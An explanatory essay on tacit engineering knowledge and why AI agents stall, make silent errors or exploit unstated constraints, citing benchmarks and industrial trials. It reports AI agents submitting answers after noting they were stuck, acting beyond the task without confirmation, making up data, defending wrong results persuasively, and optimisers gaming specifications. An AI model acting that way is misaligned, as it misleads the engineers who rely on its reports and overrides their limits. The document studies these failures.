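# Tacit Expert Knowledge and Automated Engineering: Why AI Agents Stall or Exploit Incomplete Constraints

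## Tacit knowledge and the inputs an automated system needs

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words on demand. Engineers rely on it constantly, along with much undocumented knowledge, which consists of rules they could state if asked but that no drawing, manual or program contains. This causes little trouble among colleagues, because the person doing the work usually knows the rule or knows whom to ask. Software that designs parts, runs analyses or writes code works from what people have given it. If a needed rule is missing, the software may stop or return something that looks finished but is wrong.

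The difficulty predates the software. The sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. At the time, nobody else had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electrical discharge that powers the laser tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA laser avoids the arc by firing very short pulses across the axis of the beam. The device was small and cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. But Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The British laboratories learned from people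 who already had one, through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff.

Some of this was deliberate withholding. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never gives enough for someone else to do the work. Secrecy does not explain the rest. One laboratory received equations for the curved electrodes and the impression that machining tolerances had to be small, but it could not make the electrodes. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory recognized from experience that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. One British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not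 get it to run and gave up.

Collins left open the possibility of building from written instructions. A later article gave scale drawings, coordinates and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build from it. The laboratory first telephoned the article's authors about the tolerances, then changed the electrode material from aluminium to graphite.

### What Polanyi and Collins meant by "tacit"

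The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell", which economists have since developed into an argument about automation called Polanyi's paradox. Polanyi explained the observation by how people direct their attention. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on countless muscular adjustments without attending to them, and may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they work. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, held that nobody can rely on a detail and concentrate on it at the same time. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball, for example, loses the stroke. An expert who tries to list the details therefore has to stop using them in the ordinary way. Similarly, people recognize a familiar face at a glance, yet the British police of the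 time, choosing from a file of 550 facial characteristics, could assemble only a likeness that served as one clue among others.

Even when skilled people cannot state the particulars of what they do, someone else may still discover them and build them into a machine. Polanyi accepted that motion studies reveal some of these particulars, and he gave a formula for balancing a bicycle. To correct an angle of imbalance α at speed v, the rider must steer a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by that formula, but a robot with faster reactions might, as Collins remarks in a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an article on his later work.

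Decades after the laser study, Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what prevents people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. It stays unspoken because of secrecy, or because the person who has it does not realise that someone else needs it. The role of the transformer's inductance was knowledge of this kind once one scientist had noticed it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like a cyclist's balance or a fitter's skill in filing an electrode to a template. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community, as they learn a language or how to behave in traffic. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far the finished product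 may vary and still be acceptable. An engineer makes the same sort of judgement when deciding whether a visible casting mark on a housing counts as a defect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together. He thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee. He also says that much of what the TEA laser builders had to learn was relational, which means that somebody could have told them.

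### Which gaps a better document could close

Anyone who wants to automate engineering work needs to know whether a better document would supply a missing piece of knowledge. The answer differs across five cases. People often use the word "tacit" for four of them, in which somebody has the knowledge, without distinguishing between them. They sometimes also use it for the fifth, in which nobody has the knowledge yet. A second laboratory study has examples of most of the five.

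Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow group that was trying to repeat a Moscow measurement of the quality factor (Q) of sapphire. Q is higher the more slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Moscow scientists had reported values up to 4 × 10⁸, but nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷ until 1999. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread, sets it vibrating and follows the decay with a laser. Any energy that leaks into the thread or its clamp lowers the reading. The Glasgow group passed 10⁸ in June 1999, at the end of a week's work with a visiting Moscow scientist.

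Some knowledge is written down but has not reached the system. The firm's design manual may be on a server that the software cannot open, or the rule may be in a standard that nobody attached. Access is most of the remedy, though perhaps not all of it, because having a document does not tell the reader which details matter. The Moscow group had published that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where the thread meets the crystal, and had printed a diagram with a very short suspension. The Glasgow group used a different grease and longer suspensions until they watched the visitor at work. Collins remarks that a reader could easily take the diagram for a schematic.

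Other knowledge could be written down in a sentence, but nobody has done so. The Glasgow researchers pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. The visitor took half as long, accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs and keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement. A published report was unlikely to mention this. A better document can convey such knowledge if someone thinks to include it. The obstacle is what Collins calls mismatched salience, where the expert does not realise that the newcomer needs telling and the newcomer does not know what to ask. He proposed that experimenters also report how many months and runs a result had taken, so that others would know how long to persist.

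Collins later called this statable kind of knowledge relational, and he finds it less interesting in theory than the collective kind. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, pays it closer attention because it exposes ambiguities in the line between tacit and explicit knowledge. It also deserves attention from anyone automating engineering, because it is the part of tacit knowledge that better documents can supply.

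The problem is harder when an expert can recognise a wrong answer but could not have stated the rule beforehand. One experimenter in the sapphire work could see from the band of grease a thread had left on the crystal that there was not quite enough, but he had no measure of the right amount to give anyone in advance. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *4D-ARE*, a preprint on specifying agents for business decisions, describe experts who explain a diagnosis by saying "I just see the pattern". A document with photographs, worked examples and past rejections can partly help, but a new case may still need the expert's judgement, so the process has to include a step where the expert examines it.

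No document can transfer a bodily or social skill. A text can describe how to move a file or ask for care in setting a clamp, but the reader still has to practise. Engineers can sometimes do without the bodily skill, as when a milling machine cuts an electrode that a fitter would have filed. If Collins is right, they cannot yet do without social judgement, because what counts as acceptable depends on the community that makes and uses the product.

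A device can also depend on things that nobody knows yet. People who copied early TEA lasers reproduced a short lead at the top of the device before anyone knew that its inductance mattered. Collins offered this as an instance of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the builders were simply copying the device, including the short lead, and were not responding to the lead's length. The objection seems right, and it means that even patient interviews with those builders would not have revealed the rule.

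### What people supply to a script, an optimiser and an agent

An automated design system needs five kinds of input: an objective, limits, procedures, data and tools. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as the mass of a cast aluminium bracket that holds a valve on a wall. Limits are conditions that no solution may break, such as a maximum permissible stress. Procedures prescribe how to do the work, such as the firm's approved method for calculating stress. Data include the load and the alloy's properties, and tools are the programs that draw the bracket and calculate its stress. The objective, limits and instructions that people give the system make up its stated specification. An unwritten constraint is a condition that the bracket must meet to be acceptable but that the specification omits.

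A script is a fixed sequence of commands, and its author decides the file format, units and column names in advance. When an input differs from what the author expected, the script usually fails with an error, though a change of units may go undetected. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) gives an aerospace example in which a pipeline of scripts breaks when the engine manufacturer delivers its load data in a different format.

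A numerical optimiser searches over design variables x, such as thicknesses and radii, for the values that

minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0.

The function f is the objective, and the inequalities and equalities are the constraints. Any x that satisfies the constraints counts as a permissible design, however odd it would look to an engineer. The optimiser has no background knowledge with which to detect a missing constraint.

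Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use "agent" to mean a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. The model reads the task, calls a program, reads the output and chooses the next call. It can take prose, tables and manuals as inputs, so nobody has to turn each rule into code or an inequality first. In a trial at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet-engine components, the researchers gave an agent the firm's documented practice and verified analysis tools. The agent handled four departures from the expected input, in format, units, naming and method, and produced correct results in 10 independent runs. However, the trial covered only one task at one firm, the researchers were testing their own system, and the firm had a written method for the agent to follow.

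Unlike scripts and optimisers, an agent also starts with much of what textbooks, handbooks and programming manuals contain, because its model has learned from a vast body of text. Nobody has to supply the density of aluminium, the formula for a beam in bending or typical wall thicknesses for common casting processes. However, as Pradas-Gómez and colleagues point out, an off-the-shelf model has no built-in knowledge of a particular organisation's internal tools and processes. For these, the agent depends on its context window, the text it has to work from when it answers. When that text leaves something out, the agent can use general knowledge in place of local knowledge, and the result is sometimes correct.

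Full access to data does not supply tacit knowledge either. Yu and Zhao deployed an agent that helped bank managers review their staff, and gave it all the relevant records. When a regional manager asked why the deposit completion rate was only 80%, the agent repeated the rate and added the number of customer visits per week and a figure for product sales. The numbers were accurate, but the designers had not told the agent what causes a manager would look for behind such a shortfall. This is one anecdote from the researchers' own deployment, and they call their observations preliminary, but in this case the agent had the data and the tools and still lacked the managers' sense of what mattered.

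### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Attempts to put experts' knowledge into software began long before language models. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, defined expert systems as programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems. These programs needed that knowledge in explicit form, so a "knowledge engineer" interviewed or tested a specialist and encoded the answers, often as rules. Turning what an expert knows into a form that others or a machine can use is called elicitation, and it proved slow. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, counted acquiring expert knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems, and researchers came to call the difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Learning Linear Causal Models* mentions that many tasks have no human expert to interview, which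 is the extreme form of this bottleneck.

In *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, Stefik and Conway (1982) pointed out that builders usually assumed that the knowledge existed and that they could find an expert who had it and could articulate it. They drew on their own work in chip design to consider what to do when those assumptions do not strictly hold.

Mechanical engineers met the same obstacle in knowledge-based engineering, which the review *Knowledge based engineering* (2012) places between artificial intelligence and computer-aided design. Such a system automates routine design from expert rules and geometric primitives (ready-made shapes the program can combine). Its builders have to define the primitives and an ontology (a formal vocabulary of the parts and their relations) in advance, so the system cannot handle a parameter that nobody foresaw. For that reason, Pradas-Gómez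 and colleagues judge the approach rarely viable in detailed design and certification, where methods and incoming data keep changing.

Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the work of automating a design task. In *Why Is Design Automation Software Not Everywhere?*, Schotborgh, Kokkeler and colleagues (2009) describe a program that generated compression springs from an engineering handbook and the German DIN standards, so the knowledge was already written down. The code that generated candidate springs still took 12 to 16 weeks to develop, while a comparable module for fibre-reinforced composites took about two. Across six prototypes, they saw no apparent relation between development time and the number of parameters a user could set, but they warned that the data were too weak for firm conclusions, with an assumed error of 20 to 30%. Even so, the spring program suggests that turning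 written knowledge into executable code can take substantial work.

Language models remove much of that labour, since an agent can read the page. But when knowledge engineers did the translation, they had to complete every rule, so they tended to discover which entries were empty. An agent can begin work without anyone noticing what is missing.

### Stall, silent error and exploit

Suppose that the valve pulls down on the bracket with a force F of 100 N, about the weight of 10 kg, at the end of a flat arm of length L = 60 mm, width b = 100 mm and thickness t. The highest bending stress occurs at the wall:

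σ = 6FL / (bt²).

The specification requires the lightest arm whose stress does not exceed 90 N/mm². It omits that the firm's sand foundry cannot reliably cast a wall thinner than 4 mm, which everyone in the workshop knows but no one has written down.

A stall occurs when an agent stops, loops or waits because it lacks an input it needs. For example, an agent designing a cast bracket may use a checking program that requires a minimum wall thickness. If the agent finds no value in the project files, it may run the check without one, get an error and try again, or it may send a question and wait. The engineer gets no bracket but can see that something is missing.

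A silent error is a wrong result that produces no error message and looks like a success. This time the agent fills the field with 2.5 mm, which is plausible for die casting, where a machine forces metal into a steel mould under pressure. With a 2.5 mm arm the stress is 57.6 N/mm², the casting check passes, and the agent reports a finished design that the foundry cannot make.

An exploit is a solution that scores well because it breaks an unwritten constraint or uses a flaw in the scoring. Take the casting check away and let an optimiser, or an agent that runs one, minimise the mass. Mass is proportional to t, so the search thins the arm until the stress limit stops it, at

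t = √(6FL / (bσₘₐₓ)) = √(36,000 / 9,000) = 2 mm.

The arm weighs half as much as the lightest one the foundry could cast, and all of that weight reduction comes from the missing limit. When a system that optimises a score finds an exploit like this, AI researchers usually call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

The guessed bracket and the optimised one look much alike, and neither triggers a warning, but their errors have different causes. The agent that entered 2.5 mm might as easily have entered 6 mm, which would have made the arm heavy but castable. The optimiser consistently errs towards thinness because every reduction in thickness improves the score, so a longer or more careful search returns the same 2 mm.

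## Why agents stall when an input is missing

A stall usually does less harm than a silent error or an exploit because it is visible. It still delays the work, and the engineer has to work out whether a missing input caused it.

### What counts as a stall

The simplest stall is a crash, in which a program ends with an error because it cannot process its input, as when the casting check finds no value for the minimum wall thickness. An agent that reads the error may then repeatedly try to fix it by renaming the field, searching another folder and rerunning the check, but these attempts fail because the files do not contain the number. The agent may also get caught in a loop, repeating the same steps until it reaches a limit on time or cost, or it may send the engineer a question and wait for the answer.

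The most useful way for an agent to stall is to ask for the missing input and wait, because the question tells the engineer what is missing. An agent that goes quiet gives the engineer much less to work with. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, counts a run as a request for clarification only if the agent explicitly asks for something the task needs, such as information, a constraint or permission. A run does not count if the agent only stops or expresses doubt only in its private reasoning.

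An agent may refuse a task even when it has every input it needs, for example because a safety rule forbids the task. Sending it the foundry's 4 mm limit would not change its response. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records refusals separately from clarifying questions, deferrals and empty outputs.

Lack of skill is harder to distinguish from a stall, since both can end in a string of errors. The test is to supply the missing input and run the task again. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used this test to choose the tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the missing information, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time with it. When a capable model fails such a task, the missing information is the most likely reason.

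### Why older automation stops at an unforeseen change

Even a trivial difference from what its programmer expected can stop a scripted pipeline. Suppose a script looks up the load at a point called "port", but the same point is labeled "left" in a new file. An engineer would see that the names mean the same side, but the script only compares the text, so it finds no match and stops. According to Pradas-Gómez and colleagues, knowledge-based engineering and graphical workflow platforms such as modeFRONTIER and ANSYS Workbench have the same weakness.

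Some firms have dealt with this by adding rules to cover more cases, which makes the system more complicated and creates new ways for it to fail. Others rely on experienced engineers to adapt the work each time, which is slow and leaves the firm dependent on a few people. The engineers who run an automated process are often not the ones who built it. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues note that the chain of rules can grow too long for these engineers to trace, so they have trouble finding the cause when it breaks.

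A script stops only when a change fails a check in one of its programs, such as a check of a file's syntax or a point's name. A change of units can go undetected because a force in the wrong unit is still a valid number.

After each step, an agent's model generates either another tool call or a message that stops the agent and returns control to the user. The model may stop because critical information is missing, or because a tool has failed and reasonable workarounds have failed too, but nothing forces it to stop in either case. The choice depends on the model's training and the text in its context window, so the same missing value can lead to a question in one run and a guess in another.

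### The load-processing trial at GKN Aerospace

The trial at GKN Aerospace tested an agent on both input changes that stop a script and changes that the script processes without stopping. The part was a turbine rear structure, a component of a jet engine. The engine manufacturer owns the load model for the whole engine, and GKN checks the strength of this part. In the researchers' scenario, a design change in a neighbouring component had altered the loads, so GKN had to repeat its analysis with new load data. The geometry, calculation mesh and analysis methods stayed the same. The new data delivery differed from the previous one in four ways.

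| What changed | Effect on a script written for the previous delivery |
|---|---|
| File format: YAML instead of JSON | Stops until someone writes a new parser |
| Units: imperial instead of SI | Silent error |
| Node names: right and left instead of port and starboard | The structural simulation fails later on |
| Method: multiply all forces in the x direction by 1.04 | Silent error |

Of the two silent errors, the unit error is easier to catch. If a script read pounds-force as newtons, every force would come out about 4.4 times too small, and an engineer might well notice. Leaving out the 1.04 correction would make one component of each force about 4% too low, which would look normal.

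The engine manufacturer had sent the correction separately from the raw data, but the agent's task description stated it, so it was not tacit knowledge. The agent had to read the instruction and apply it at the right point. It found the other changes by examining the input files and the previous analysis. The trial therefore tested whether an agent can adapt to changed inputs and follow written instructions, not whether it can discover an unwritten rule.

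Two GKN engineers each worked through the load preparation with an agent. One, who was used to working with agents, asked for a plan. The agent listed all four changes and proposed seven steps. The engineer approved the plan, let the agent finish, and then checked its script and files. The other engineer, who had not worked this way before, asked for one step at a time and inspected each result before requesting the next. Both ended up with the same output. This shows that either style of supervision can work on this task, but two people are too few to show which works better.

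The researchers also ran the agent 10 times without an engineer on a longer task, in which it prepared the loads, rebuilt the simulation model and ran it through a mock connection to the firm's computing server. A domain expert checked the logs and results by hand and judged all 10 runs correct. In another version, the researchers told the agent to stop and notify the engineer if the inputs did not match the written practice. In all 10 runs, it identified all four discrepancies and stopped before calling the loads tool. The same agent could therefore adapt to the changes or stop because of them, depending on its instructions.

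Ten successes are less conclusive than they may sound. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run, it passes k runs in a row with probability pᵏ. Setting pᵏ to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that the result supports at 95% confidence:

p = 0.05^(1/k).

For k = 10 this is about 74%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues calculate that showing a success rate of 90% would take 29 consecutive passes, and showing 99% would take 299. Even then, the figure would hold only for the tested combination of model, instructions, tools and documents. The perfect score also came after the researchers had corrected badly described tools and moved from smaller models to a larger one, Claude Opus 4.6, during development.

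GKN's experienced engineers had been using their own knowledge to fill gaps in the written practice. The team discovered some of these missing steps while developing the agent and had to add them. The 10 correct runs therefore show what the agent could do after people had supplied the missing steps. The researchers also state that their approach is unsuitable where most of the engineering knowledge is tacit, because an agent cannot use knowledge that isn't in a document or a tool.

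### Whether agents notice a gap and ask

If no document contains the missing step, an agent can still ask someone. Researchers test this by taking a task that models can do and giving some of the information only to a simulated person, whom the agent can question.

Agents do much better when they have to ask for missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 reports of software problems, cutting details such as code snippets and error messages. Six models then tried to fix the problems from the shortened reports, either alone or with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report. All six solved more problems with the questions, by up to 74%. With them, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report.

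The same models were much worse at deciding whether to ask. In a second experiment, the researchers gave them a mixture of full and shortened reports and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, this fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports. But with the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however the prompt was worded. These are older models, but the researchers had removed more than people usually leave out, so the gaps should have been easy to spot.

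The models also differed in what they asked when they had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first, then asked the user roughly four questions, mostly about what the software should do. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six but learned little more than Claude Sonnet 4, partly because some of the answers were already in the code. Deepseek-v2 often asked for implementation details that a user would be unlikely to know.

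HiL-Bench makes the gaps harder to see, because most come to light only after the agent has started work. Each of its 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half software changes, has three to five pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For instance, a query might ask for "quick" pit stops in motor racing when nothing in the database defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answers only those that target a real gap. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

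| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, agent decides whether to ask | Software, full information | Software, agent decides whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops overstate how bad the models are at asking, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. On the database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in about 14% of runs. Still, missing roughly four in ten gaps is poor for an agent that can ask a colleague.

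The failures took different forms. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing, so they went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often stalled, exploring at length without carrying out the decisive step. In 45% of the "alignment" failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A user who could have seen the stall may instead take the wrong answer for a finished result.

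Some of this reluctance to ask comes from the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on tasks from the same benchmark. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, solved 7% with its default settings and 53% after the researchers gave it an extra tool for asking questions and strict instructions to use it. Similar changes raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had begun to implement a solution. Training can also help. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions, and it asked better ones and solved more tasks. After training only on database queries, it also improved on software tasks, which suggests that it had learned something general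 about noticing missing information.

The newest models do better when they begin the job by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent was told to clarify the critical details by questioning a simulated client, and then wrote the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent answered questions about what the client wanted.

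GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on understanding the requirements, and its software passed every acceptance test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% and passed every test in 63. Some of the failures will be ordinary programming mistakes rather than the result of a question the agent should have asked. GPT-6 Astra had also extracted the requirements from the original client conversations, which may have favoured it. The simulated client worked from a complete list of requirements, which an engineer with tacit knowledge does not have.

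Agents that aren't told to ask for clarification often carry on without it. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied how clearly each version stated the action and its target. When information was missing, the agents mostly guessed, and they stalled much less often. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The agents ran without the usual confirmation of each action, so nobody could intervene.

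### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would make an agent useless, so it needs some way to decide. Let p be the chance that its guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a question, including the engineer's time and any delay. If the answer would remove the error, the agent should ask when

pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

Suppose a bad batch of brackets costs 5,000 and a question costs 50. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess exceeds a threshold of 50/5,000, or 1%. An agent that puts the chance at 10% expects to lose 500 by guessing, so it asks. An agent that puts it at 0.5% expects to lose 25, so it goes ahead. If only half of all answers would settle the matter, the threshold doubles to 2%.

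Developers can lower c as well as improve the estimate of p. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can keep doing work that does not depend on the reply, so waiting causes less delay. This is the company's own description, not an independent test.

Estimating p and L is the difficult part. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently, but many of its questions are unnecessary. CONTRA instead generates programs under alternative answers to a proposed question and checks whether their behaviour differs. If it does not, the agent can skip the question because a wrong guess would do no harm. Agents trained with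 *CLEAT* (2026) judged whether an instruction needed clarification with 83.95% accuracy and asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones.

All of these methods work only if the agent already has some doubt. When the casting check has an empty field for minimum wall thickness, the agent can see that a number is missing and estimate the risk of guessing it. Without the check, nothing in the files mentions casting limits. The agent may have small doubts about the load or the alloy, and put the chance of a wrong design at 0.5%. In fact the foundry cannot make the 2 mm arm, so the loss of 5,000 is certain, but an agent following the rule would still choose to save the 50.

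A larger potential loss does not solve this. With a loss of 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.25% and the agent asks about the load or the alloy, because those are the inputs it is unsure of. Comparing several designs does not help either if they all ignore the foundry's limit, because they will not differ on it.

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, uses a formula from software engineering that makes the difficulty plain:

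S, K ⊢ R.

A specification S guarantees the real requirement R only together with domain knowledge K. The agent can check its design against every line of S, but not against a fact missing from its copy of K, and it may have no sign that the fact is missing.

An agent can discover some of these gaps by working on the task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a HiL-Bench query, with no access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Exploring the database had revealed many gaps that the model could not have seen from the description, so it could ask about them. But the researchers required every gap in the benchmark to have some basis in the task materials. Nothing in a stress calculation points to the foundry's limit, so an agent would probably do worse on constraints of this kind than its benchmark score suggests.

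If the agent finishes by asking whether there is anything else it should know, a foundry engineer may still not think to mention a limit that everyone in the workshop takes for granted, which is Collins's problem of mismatched salience. It is better to base p on the firm's records than on the agent's own doubts. If one in five earlier designs came back for reasons outside the specification, p is about 20% and spending 50 is clearly worthwhile, even though nobody can name the missing rule. Because the agent has no specific question to ask, the 50 should pay for a foundry engineer to look at the drawing.

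## Plausible guesses that produce silent errors

An agent that does not notice a gap fills it with something reasonable and carries on, as with the bracket's 2.5 mm wall. Finding the fault then takes someone who already knows the missing rule.

### Where the guess comes from

A language model writes a script piece by piece, favouring whatever is likely given the text before it. A simulation script needs a number of time steps, and people rarely publish scripts with blanks in them, so the model fills in a number. If nothing in its context window bears on the choice, the number is likely to be one that is common in manuals, tutorials and other people's scripts.

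A default of this kind can be wrong in the same way every time. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, tested an agent that writes input for LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating the motion of atoms. One task was to measure how far lithium ions spread through a battery electrolyte, with any overall drift of the system removed. The LAMMPS measuring command has an option called "com", for centre of mass, which sounds right for this but corrupts the measurement by subtracting the average motion of the selected ions instead of the whole system. Only one of 100 scripts passed. Every failed script misused that option, and none had a syntax error. Adding a stronger model to mark the relevant passages of the manual raised the pass rate to 66%. Comparing several runs would not have exposed the mistake, because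 nearly all of them made it.

Making a request vaguer does not reliably prompt agents to ask a question either. Ji and colleagues found that when the intended action was at its vaguest, agents stopped pointing out missing information and went back to guessing or deferring. Agents also often miss clues to unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with hidden requirements, such as a privacy limit, that an agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed 48.3% of them.

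### Why agents repair crashes and miss wrong results

When a script crashes, the agent can see from the error message that something is wrong, and usually where. It edits the script and runs it again, and if the message disappears, the repair has probably worked. A silent error produces no message. To catch one, the agent would have to compare the result with what an expert would expect, which it often doesn't know.

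Park and colleagues illustrate this with the time step, the interval by which a simulation advances the atoms. Suppose the user asks for 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If the agent uses 1 femtosecond, it wastes computing time but gets a valid answer. If it uses 10, the simulation crashes, so the agent can see the mistake and correct it. If it uses 3, the simulation finishes but its thermodynamics are wrong. This last mistake is the most harmful because it can be detected only in the script.

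Sometimes the output is plainly odd and the agent still accepts it. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents try to reproduce published physics papers, one agent wrote electrodynamics scripts that ran without error and produced zero output. Agents almost never traced such anomalies to their cause. They typically accepted the output, and in the worst cases made up data.

When questioned, an agent may defend its error more persuasively instead of correcting it. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher new to the field using AI assistants to simulate graphene growing on copper foil. Growth should slow as graphene covers the foil, but the simulation left out the term for this. Together with other mistakes, the omission made the surface fill about 200 times too fast. The simulation converged, and over three revisions the agent justified the wrong results with sophisticated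 arguments about reaction and transport rates. In a separate error, a gas velocity of 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s remained through 13 further prompts. This was one project by one novice, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Instructions drawn from the literature greatly reduced the number of prompts needed for the final stage, but errors of both kinds still occurred.

A second agent can check the first agent's work, but it needs the missing knowledge too. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) paired an agent that wrote mathematical models of materials with an inspector agent that checked them against nine physical constraints. When the prompts named the constraints without explaining them, the pair became consistently less reliable. The inspector also doubted whether the models met constraints that they did meet.

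### A force field that passed its test

In the clearest worked example, *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) of Rice University gave an agent a research project on CuInP₂S₆, a layered crystal of copper, indium, phosphorus and sulphur. The crystal is ferroelectric, meaning it has a built-in electric polarisation that an applied field can reverse. Each copper atom sits either above or below the middle of its layer, with an energy barrier between the two positions. The researchers wanted to study the switching of the polarisation, which happens when copper atoms cross that barrier.

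They planned to study it with molecular dynamics, in which a program repeatedly calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms a tiny step. Calculating the forces from quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers train a machine-learning model, called a force field, to predict them.

In the first task, the agent had to train a "student" force field to imitate a published "teacher". It would simulate the crystal with the teacher, collect snapshots of the atoms with their forces, and train students on them. It would then improve the students by active learning. In each round it would run a student, find snapshots on which the students' predictions differed, get the correct forces from the teacher, and retrain. It could stop after five rounds, or once the average force error fell below 0.10 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström) on test data kept out of training. The researchers deliberately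 left the temperatures and simulation lengths to the agent.

The agent chose simulations of 1 picosecond, or 500 steps of 2 femtoseconds. It used an invalid setting and tried to store 102 MB of data in a database that could not hold it. It fixed both problems without help. It then trained two students and tested them on another short simulation. The error was 0.082, below the limit, so the agent stopped before the first round of active learning. The job took 44 minutes.

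In 1 picosecond, a copper atom only vibrates around its starting position. Zhang and Yakobson say that an expert would know to allow at least about 10 picoseconds for crossings. No copper atom had crossed the barrier at any temperature, so the students had no examples of the motion they needed to learn. Keeping the test data out of training guarded against a student that had only memorised its snapshots, but the test data came from the same kind of short simulation and also contained no crossings.

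For the second run, the researchers told the agent to read the paper that introduced the teacher and save notes on its method. They also added one sentence requiring at least 20 picoseconds per temperature.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each teacher simulation | 1 ps | 20 ps |
| Temperatures | Five, from 200 to 500 K | 100, 300, 500 and 800 K |
| Copper positions across the middle of the layer | None | 38% at 500 K, 45% at 800 K |
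| First force error (eV/Å) | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Rounds of active learning | 0 | 2 |
| Final force error (eV/Å) | 0.082 | 0.098 |

The longer simulations made the test harder, and the first error, 0.103, was slightly too high for the agent to stop. The first round of active learning did not lower it. In the second round, the agent explored higher temperatures. At 1,000 K it kept only 26 of 501 snapshots because the students' disagreement on the rest suggested unphysical distortions. After retraining, the error fell to 0.098 and the agent stopped.

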